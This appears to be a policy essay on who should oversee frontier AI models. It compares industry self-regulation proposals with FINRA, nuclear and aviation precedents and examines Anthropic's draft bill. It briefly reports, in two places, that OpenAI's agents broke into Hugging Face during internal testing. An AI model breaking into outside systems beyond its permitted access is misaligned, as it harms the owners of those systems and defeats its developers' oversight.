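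Good security reduces the danger without shutting evaluators out. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes phishing-resistant logins, a list of approved devices, and controls that limit researchers to test transcripts from models they have permission to study. At Anthropic, METR's team uses the company's hardware. Evaluators should also sign confidentiality agreements. They should not own or trade shares in Anthropic, now a listed company, because they may learn about a delayed model before investors do.

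Trade secrets are more difficult, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what an outsider needs to judge a risk. NDTV reports that this has caused disputes over redactions. METR's right to challenge a redaction publicly helps, but METR can't reveal the redacted text, so readers have to guess whether Anthropic is hiding a valuable technique or an embarrassing failure. An arbitrator with access to the full text could settle a dispute within a few days. The company would have to show that publishing the passage would help a competitor or an attacker, and the rest of the report could be published in the meantime.

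## Regulators run by the industry

Even an honest auditor needs a standard to check against and someone willing to act on a bad report. A self-regulatory organisation could supply both. AI companies would fund it and help run it, and it would write rules, approve auditors and punish members. Brokers and nuclear operators have had organisations like this for decades, and in 2026 several people proposed something similar for AI.

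### Four proposals

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known plan in July. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he wants a government-backed body to test frontier models for their most dangerous capabilities. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development. Companies would at first volunteer their models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the idea.

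The Trump administration was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the new regulator would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that AI companies and Wall Street firms would set standards together. The administration hadn't decided how to fund the regulator or which tests it would run.

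Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body to set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. They haven't explained how it would enforce those standards. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work in September.

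Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, distrusts any regulator whose head the president can fire. He wants an independent board to write the standards and auditors to check that companies follow them. His model is international accounting, where a committee set up by the profession wrote the rules from 1973. The SEC refused to recognise the rules unless the committee changed, and in 2001 a board of full-time members replaced it. The members gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they didn't control. But the foundation took donations, and when it asked Enron for money, the company wanted to know whether giving would bring it better access, according to an email that came out in a Senate hearing in 2002.

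| Proposal | Who would govern it | Who would pay | What it could do to a rule-breaker | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A board with an independent majority | Mostly the AI companies | Nothing at first, later keep a model off the US market | Doesn't exist yet |
| The administration's plan | A regulator under the SEC or the Treasury | Undecided | Undecided | Apparently stalled |
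| The companies' Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undisclosed | Presumably its members | Undisclosed | Apparently not launched, though the companies hoped to start by early 2027 |
| Gadinis's standards board | Full-time members without ties to the companies | A separate foundation, if it follows accounting | Nothing by itself | One professor's proposal |

None of these bodies regulates anyone yet. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan, reports that no new law or real enforcement followed in the eleven weeks after Dario Amodei's September essay.

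### Brokers and nuclear operators

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. Its members fund it, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to belong, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. In 2016 FINRA expelled 24 firms and barred more than 500 people.

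The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as standards written by the industry. An AI body would have very few such federal laws to enforce.

FINRA's record is mixed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC overseeing it. Both FINRA and the SEC missed Bernard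 Madoff's fraud for years.

The nuclear industry is a more encouraging case. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) just nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46%, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, so one plant's failure was hurting every operator. INPO sends experts from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. It gives the plant a confidential grade, and the chief executives hear how their plants compare. The operators' mutual insurer requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

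Federal law also requires all operators to contribute if an accident at another operator's plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. They could owe more than $150 million for each of their reactors.

Peer pressure wasn't always enough. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

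American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the late 1990s than in the early 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC had tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to separate their effects. Both INPO and the NRC missed the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid.

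*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (L.A. Times, 2026), written by a member of INPO's advisory board, credits INPO with concentrating on learning about risks and leaving punishment to others. It concedes that AI companies may not want to lend their best engineers or reveal their secrets to each other. This is a serious difference from the nuclear industry, because most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies that lost little by showing one another their problems, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

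### Chemical plants and the 737 MAX

In the late 1980s, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. A gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the industry needed to improve its reputation. The main trade association required its members to take part. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention, and reported on their own progress.

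Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the yearly figures on toxic releases that federal law requires plants to report, covering about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

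The companies that joined already tended to be dirtier than others in their sector, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that this happened because nobody outside the companies checked their claims and the association hadn't expelled anyone for failing to comply. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. The plants reported their own figures, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the study didn't measure, but the result doesn't support the idea that joining made a company cleaner.

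In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that membership raised pollution, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate 2013 study, they found that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion makes the national news and damages every chemical company's reputation, while few people notice one plant's routine emissions. If so, self-regulation may work better against dramatic AI accidents than against slow harms such as chatbots that encourage dependence.

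With Boeing's 737 MAX, by contrast, a public regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), kept the final say but relied on the company for much of the work of certifying the aircraft. The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings made an automatic system called MCAS push their noses down.

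A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and that Boeing had classed such a delay as potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

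The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so weak penalties can't fully explain the failure. Delegation had also worked well in aviation for decades. But the regulator couldn't punish a fault it didn't know about, and the people best placed to report it worked for Boeing.

### What separates the successes from the failures

INPO did best of the four cases and had the most favourable conditions. It could inspect plants itself, a poor grade cost the operator money, a public regulator could shut the plant, and an accident at one plant hurt every operator. Companies in Responsible Care shared a reputation but faced no real checks or sanctions. Boeing's regulator had plenty of power but lacked the facts. Four cases can't show exactly how much each condition matters, but an invented example shows why the conditions depend on one another.

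Suppose five AI companies agree to split the cost of any accident equally. One of them runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost $50 billion, and could remove the risk by spending $200 million. If it had to pay for the whole accident, the repair would reduce its expected losses by $500 million, so it would make the repair. Under the agreement it would pay only $10 billion, so the repair would reduce its expected losses by $100 million, which is less than the repair costs. The other four companies expect to lose $400 million between them, so they have good reason to force the repair. But they can do so only if they know about the fault and can punish the company for ignoring it, so sharing the losses makes safety worse unless the agreement includes inspections and sanctions.

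Public oversight provides the sanctions that competitors hesitate to use against each other. The political scientist David Karpf makes this point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), responding to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, but an AI company has much less reason to listen to a voluntary body that it could leave the day before a bad report.

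### Scoring the AI proposals

| Body | Sanctions | Public oversight | Shared losses | Checkable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Can end a firm's business | SEC | Limited | Trading records and inspections |
| INPO | Insurance costs and peer pressure | NRC | Large | Inspections on site |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None in practice | None over the programme | Large for accidents, small for pollution | Members' own reports |
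| Boeing's delegated staff | The FAA could refuse approval | FAA | Boeing paid mainly for its own accidents | The FAA relied on Boeing |
| Hassabis's body | Strong once the tests are compulsory | Planned | Mostly reputation | Good at release, weak before it |
| The administration's plan | Undecided | Planned | Some, if banks have a say | Undecided |
| The companies' body | Undisclosed | None | Mostly reputation | Depends on the auditors' access |
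| Gadinis's board | None unless a law adds them | Perhaps a veto over board members | Mostly reputation | Good if auditors have full access |

Hassabis's plan scores best, but only in its later, compulsory form. Its main weakness is that it tests models only shortly before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a review 30 days before launch might have come too late. The body would need to inspect training and internal use as well. Hassabis also hasn't explained how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, although he wants the rules to cover them.

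Wall Street's role may be the most useful feature of the administration's plan. Banks lose money if a model helps criminals attack them, so they have a reason to object to weak tests. But banks also buy AI and invest in AI companies, and they wouldn't represent hospitals or power companies that have the same worry.

The companies' own body currently resembles Responsible Care more than FINRA, because it has no public regulator above it and no known way to punish anyone. The companies could improve it by giving the board an independent majority, publishing every member's results and signing contracts with large penalties for breaking the rules. They could also require members to pay for part of the damage from each other's accidents. They haven't announced such terms, but the plan is unfinished and they may still do so.

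AI companies probably don't suffer much from each other's accidents. Anthropic listed at a record valuation four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, by which time it had also disclosed incidents of its own. Investors might react very differently to an accident that killed people. Until one happens, a self-regulator for AI can't count on the fear of each other's accidents that united the nuclear operators.

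The Council on Foreign Relations also points out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that there's no settled science of testing these models. Its three experts would separate the funding as well as the work, so companies would pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define "safe."

That separation would answer part of Gabriela Ramos's complaint in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*. She objects that Hassabis's plan would give companies too much influence over the body's funding and operation, and that companies shouldn't decide how much risk society accepts. Even a well-run self-regulator should leave that decision to a legislature.

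### Agreeing to slow down

Competitors who agree on how fast to develop a product may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids them to restrict competition among themselves. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, thinks a bare agreement to restrain innovation probably wouldn't survive in court (*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, 2026). He doesn't trust companies to choose the best pace for society, because they would choose the most profitable one.

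In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that would cut exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting they had done so. An agreement among AI companies to slow development could likewise slow the work that makes AI safer, especially if the companies also stopped competing on safety.

Common safety standards are much easier to defend in court. Around 600 private bodies set standards in the US, and Hovenkamp says courts nearly always approve a reasonable process, though they intervene when members abuse it. In one case, makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes against a plastic competitor regardless of its merits. A frontier company could do something similar by backing a test that only closed models can pass. The chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere already accuses the largest American laboratories of forming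 a "cartel" in the name of safety, eNCA reports.

The companies may therefore need less protection than they ask for. Each can delay its own model, as Anthropic did in November, and they can usually adopt common tests and warn each other about dangerous faults. Agreeing on training speeds or launch dates carries much more legal risk. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse." That may be unfair to executives who fear prosecution for an honest safety agreement, but a broad exemption would also protect dishonest agreements. Congress could limit any exemption to incidents, tests and safeguards, exclude prices and launch dates, and have officials attend the companies' meetings.

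A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid most of the problem, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with each other. They can also lobby together for such a law. This is a strong reason to let a public authority set the pace, even if a private body writes the tests.

### Speed, skill and cost

Supporters of self-regulation argue that government doesn't have the people or equipment to regulate AI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. She concludes that outsiders need more capacity, but her figures also support the case for self-regulation. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further and claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules. A private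 body could pay more than the civil service and change a test within weeks.

The argument about skill is the strongest of the three, though it mainly supports employing people from industry. FINRA and INPO use industry experts, but a public agency can still overrule them or act itself. An article in Lawfare favours this kind of federally supervised body for AI, partly because no company wants to slow down alone.

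Cost is a weaker argument, because companies can pay for a regulator without controlling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates. Industry has also moved more slowly than promised. Hassabis wanted the regulator he proposed to be working before the end of 2026, but five months after his essay it still hadn't opened, though Congress has been no faster.

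Self-regulation might also be better than nothing while Congress debates, but it may make a law seem less urgent. The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, writes that companies govern themselves "in part to stave off federal or state intervention." Relying on a private body instead of a law may be reasonable if the body works, but if it doesn't, the public may find out only after an accident.

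### Khan's and Wheeler's objections

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, sees a precedent in the schemes Meta began around 2018 to oversee its own behaviour. They seemed to her designed mainly to keep the government away, and jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. She would apply existing laws on negligence, defective products and consumer protection to AI companies immediately. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies.

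Meta was one company supervising itself, so its failure doesn't show that rivals backed by a public regulator would also fail. The failure is stronger evidence against the companies' own body, which would have no such backing. Hovenkamp objects to an earlier version of Khan's view, arguing that if lawsuits were enough, the country wouldn't have so many safety standards. Khan's call for mandatory testing largely answers that objection.

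Khan also says Amodei wants AI companies to police themselves, but that is only part of Amodei's position. In November, Amodei repeated his June call for mandatory tests and a government power to block models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His essay says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

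Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, would give industry a larger role. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, an essay for the think tank Brookings, Wheeler and Levin (2024) propose a supervised process for writing standards, a market that rewards companies for exceeding them, and continuing checks on whether companies comply. They warn that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies will cut corners and leave society to bear the consequences. Wheeler returned to the subject in a September 2026 article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

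Supervision can also fail, as it did with Madoff and the 737 MAX, so Wheeler and Levin's plan needs a public agency with its own engineers and a legal right to inspect the models. It also needs an agency head who can withstand White House pressure, which Gadinis doubts any American regulator can now do.

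## Who should have the final say in government

If no American regulator can withstand a president, giving an agency power over AI companies may mean giving that power to the president. A court or Congress could have the final say instead, but each has weaknesses.

Voters can remove members of Congress, so Congress is the natural place to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is far too slow to judge individual models. An agency can hire people to test models and can act within days if the law lets it. However, companies may hold much of the real authority, and the president can usually dismiss the agency's head. Federal judges are the most independent because they serve for life, and they normally have to explain their decisions. But few know much about AI, and they can act only when somebody brings a case.

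The president and his department heads can act fastest. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and two of its newest models were unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreigner could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order on voluntary testing which stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

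Six days after the letter, Duncan (2026) reported that the government had given no official explanation and that House members from both parties were demanding one. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. The models may have been dangerous, but without published reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether Commerce was protecting the public or punishing a company it disliked.

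### Anthropic's draft bill, clause by clause

Anthropic's draft federal bill looks like a response to that experience. Anthropic (2026) had published the ideas behind the bill as a policy framework in June, so readers can compare the two and see which options the company chose for the bill.

The framework applies to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Setting a computing threshold is partly a technical question, because engineers can estimate how much computing a dangerous model needs. But the financial tests could exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and whether to accept that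 risk for the sake of startups is a value question. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, because the rules would cover some of its competitors and miss others. David Sacks has complained that a lower threshold could cover much of Silicon Valley.

**When the government may stop a model.** The draft would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring 50 people. This test covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Stanciuc notes that the figures mirror California's laws, but California uses them to define the risks that companies must assess and report. It makes sense to require a report on a danger long before anyone is sure of it. Using the same figures to decide when a model may be blocked, and also requiring the danger to be imminent, favours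 the company much more. The choice of figures is a value judgment, and Anthropic has a stake in it because it earns money for as long as a model stays on sale.

The draft lets the Commerce Department suspend a model and forbids every other federal department, agency and officer to do so. Suppose three departments could each act alone, and each had a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. If their decisions were independent, having three departments instead of one would raise the chance of stopping the dangerous model from 60% to about 94%, but it would also raise the chance of stopping the safe one from 10% to about 27%. Choosing between those errors is a value judgment, and Anthropic has already suffered from one of them. In practice, adding departments would help less than this, because the same president can give orders to all of them.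 A court or a state would add a more independent opinion.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even if the Commerce Department found an imminent danger, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Hashim adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws in 2024, but they usually still give some weight to an agency's technical findings. Under this clause, a judge with no training in AI would decide the facts afresh as well.

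The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. This wording favours the company, though a judge who had just heard evidence of an imminent catastrophe would be unlikely to overlook that harm.

The burden of proof may matter more. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and withholding it would cost the public $1 billion in total. The public would be better off if the judge blocked it, because that would prevent $2 billion of expected damage. But Commerce would lose if it had to prove that the damage was more likely than not, while the company would lose if it had to prove that the chance was below 1%. A judge might read "foreseeable" as requiring much less than a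 50% chance, but the developer's lawyers would surely dispute that.

Anthropic's June framework offered a compromise for imminent dangers. An agency could issue an order first, and a court would cancel it if the court didn't agree within a set period. The draft bill leaves out this compromise.

The draft would pre-empt state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. According to Hashim, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could then tighten the rules. Under the June framework's proposal, Congress would not override state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, which included a way to license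 evaluators. How much power to leave the states is a question of values, and a company that wants fewer regulators has a stake in the answer.

Anthropic told Reuters that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments," according to CNA. A clear legal power to do this would be better than improvised use of export controls. Hashim also says the draft has stronger security rules than the FRONTIER Act. On 18 October Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would rewrite the pre-emption clause, reconsider the thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. No revised text seems to have appeared by early December.

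### Other plans for the final say

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

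The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone, and Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the security clearances to replace it. But the agency also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want a model that is good at hacking. It is part of the Defense Department, which has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic.

If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Suppose the agency can review two models at once, each review takes the full 60 days, and five companies submit models in the same week. Three of the five models could then go on sale unreviewed. If a review ran late, the company could instead be limited to releasing the model to vetted customers, which would give the company some revenue and the NSA more time.

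OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, leaves the decision to release a model with the developer. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments." The company would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI did not finish in time, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. The two positions are compatible if Congress sets binding limits on the companies, but the blueprint contains no limit that would stop a release.

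SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) points out that OpenAI wants civilian scientists to do a job the White House has given to the NSA. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique with the same title as the blueprint, warns that the blueprint's main requirements depend on prerequisites OpenAI hasn't stated. In *Of course the government should regulate AI*, a Los Angeles Times columnist doubts that CAISI would be independent, because nearly every AI company belongs to a standards consortium run by CAISI's parent agency.

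Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would shift the burden of proof to AI companies. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of a high-risk system in a government facility before releasing it, and federal inspectors could order it shut down. Jayapal hasn't yet turned the framework into a bill or defined "AI company."

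Lina Khan supports the charter idea, noting that banks and nuclear operators already have to meet public conditions before they do business. But banks don't usually need an act of Congress to open. A company whose survival depended on a vote every ten years would have an even stronger reason to spend money on elections, and a hostile majority could refuse a charter for reasons unrelated to safety. The new authority could judge companies of every size more consistently, within limits Congress had set.

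The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's latest sales rate, 3% of a year's sales would be about $2 billion, whereas California can fine the company at most $1 million per violation. For models that were already on the European market in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

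The European Commission can act without a judge's permission, though the EU's Court of Justice can review its decisions. The Commission has its own interests at stake, because it also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States.

| Plan | Who decides | On what evidence | Who bears the burden of proof | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Commerce's case, which may draw on evaluators' reports | Commerce | The model stays on sale |
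| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The government | The model stays on sale |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | The model and the company's information about it | Mostly the NSA, which must find what needs fixing | The company may release the model after the deadline |
| National AI Charter | Congress or a new authority for companies, federal testers for high-risk systems | Tests in government facilities | The company | The company can't operate or release the system |
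| OpenAI's blueprint | The company | CAISI's evaluation and the company's own tests | Nobody, though the company must explain its response | The company may release the model |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents and its own tests | The Commission | The model stays on sale |

The last column may be the most important, because overloaded governments often fail to act. Only Jayapal's plan keeps a dangerous model off the market when officials do nothing, but it would also keep a useful one off. That is a reason to require approval only for irreversible releases and put the burden on the government for the rest.

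### The government's own conflicts of interest

Several of these plans rely on the Commerce Department, which has conflicts of its own. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about chip exports, Lau and colleagues report. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips, when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the House investigation hasn't established that anyone acted improperly. But a government department, like a company, can have a conflict of interest even if no one in it acts improperly.

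The government also has a financial interest. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. When Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China that December, he said the government would receive 25% of the proceeds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra taxes. That estimate relies on the group's own assumptions, but an official who believed it would have a strong reason to dislike state safety laws.

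Competition with China can bias even officials who have nothing to gain personally. National security is a public interest, and a long delay to an American model could harm it. But an official who thinks mainly about winning the race may underestimate the danger of an accident at home. The EFF, a digital rights group, says the administration has cut back AI regulation in the name of winning that race, yet has repeatedly imposed arbitrary sanctions on one company. Political loyalty could explain that pattern better than any consistent view of risk.

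A president can easily pass his own conflicts of interest on to an agency. He can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time, and Supreme Court decisions since 2020 have made it harder for Congress to protect other agency heads from dismissal. He can also influence companies. In November, Nvidia's directors brought back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them to do so.

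The president has less power over the states, because he can't repeal their laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that the Federal Trade Commission can't override them without Congress either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). State laws can therefore protect the public when a federal agency is unwilling to act, which is a good reason for Congress to override only those that are weaker than federal law. Somebody would have to decide which law is weaker, and that could be hard if, for example, a state required more frequent but less thorough audits. A court could probably judge this better than an agency whose own rules are in question.

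### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government's interests as a customer led to its worst conflict with an AI company. The government had used Anthropic's models in classified systems for years. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use them to kill people autonomously or to spy on Americans. The Defense Department then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Tech Policy Press compares to treating it as a foreign saboteur.

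The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law. A senior official said the military wouldn't let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important capability, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Nobody elected Anthropic to set military policy, and commanders can't easily plan an operation if a supplier may object halfway through.

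Anthropic sued in March, claiming that the designation violated its freedom of speech and right to due process, exceeded the department's legal powers, and was arbitrary. It also had a practical argument, which was that it knows better than most generals how often its model makes mistakes. That knowledge matters more for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where the main question is what a government should be allowed to know about its citizens. Congress has also passed few laws on the subject, so calling a use lawful settles little. Four senior senators from the two parties wrote in a letter to both sides that "contract negotiations are not the ideal context in which to establish policy."

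On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The order protects Anthropic while the case continues but doesn't finally decide who is right. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the two sides were still in court in June.

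Anthropic's refusal is closer to ordinary freedom of contract than to a company taking the final say over a military decision. A final say binds people who disagree, but the Pentagon could still buy a model from another company. OpenAI soon announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and claimed that the contract had similar and even stricter limits. If that is accurate, the original dispute may have been less about the limits than about who would interpret them.

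A company's refusal comes closer to a final say when the government has no alternative. If Anthropic sold the only adequate model, or if every supplier agreed on the same restrictions, suppliers would in effect be making military policy. So would a company that could switch off a model during an operation. A contract can deal with that danger by fixing the permitted uses in advance and requiring months of notice before the supplier withdraws. Congress could go further and decide which uses to allow, which would settle that value question for every supplier.

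If the government dislikes Anthropic's terms, it too can walk away, as any customer can. Calling the company a security risk goes much further, because it can push other defence contractors to drop Anthropic too. Ordinary customers don't have that power, so a court should ask for evidence of an actual security risk before the government uses it.

### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans have little confidence in either the government or companies to handle AI well. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults, and 62% had "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, while 59% had as little confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The two questions are about different jobs, so the small gap doesn't show that people would rather leave regulation to companies. The survey also found that 58% worried more that the government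 wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

Poll results depend partly on the wording and timing of the question. In spring 2025, Pew asked Americans how much they trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 44% trusted it while 47% didn't. Gallup asked about priorities that year and found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

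People seem to want the government to regulate AI, even though many doubt that it will do it well. None of these questions was about who should decide whether to release a particular model, and all of them predate the incidents of 2026. The exit poll from November's elections measured how much AI mattered to voters, not who they thought should govern it.

### Splitting the decision

No single branch of government combines knowledge, speed, independence and accountability, so it would be better to divide the decision. Congress could set the acceptable level of risk and review it every year or two. An expert agency could decide whether a model exceeded that level and, if the agency published its reasons, suspend the model for 14 days. A judge would then have to confirm the suspension or let it lapse. She could appoint her own technical experts and hear classified evidence in private.

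The law should also deal with an agency that won't act. It could let an accredited evaluator or a state attorney general ask the same judge for an order, so that a president couldn't protect a favoured company just by telling Commerce to do nothing. Companies would face more lawsuits, some of them frivolous. The judge could limit these by requiring test results before hearing a case.

Companies would also gain from this arrangement. If it had existed in June, Commerce would have had to publish its reasons on the day it sent Lutnick's letter and persuade a judge by 26 June. If Commerce had failed, Anthropic could have put its models back on sale four days earlier than it did.
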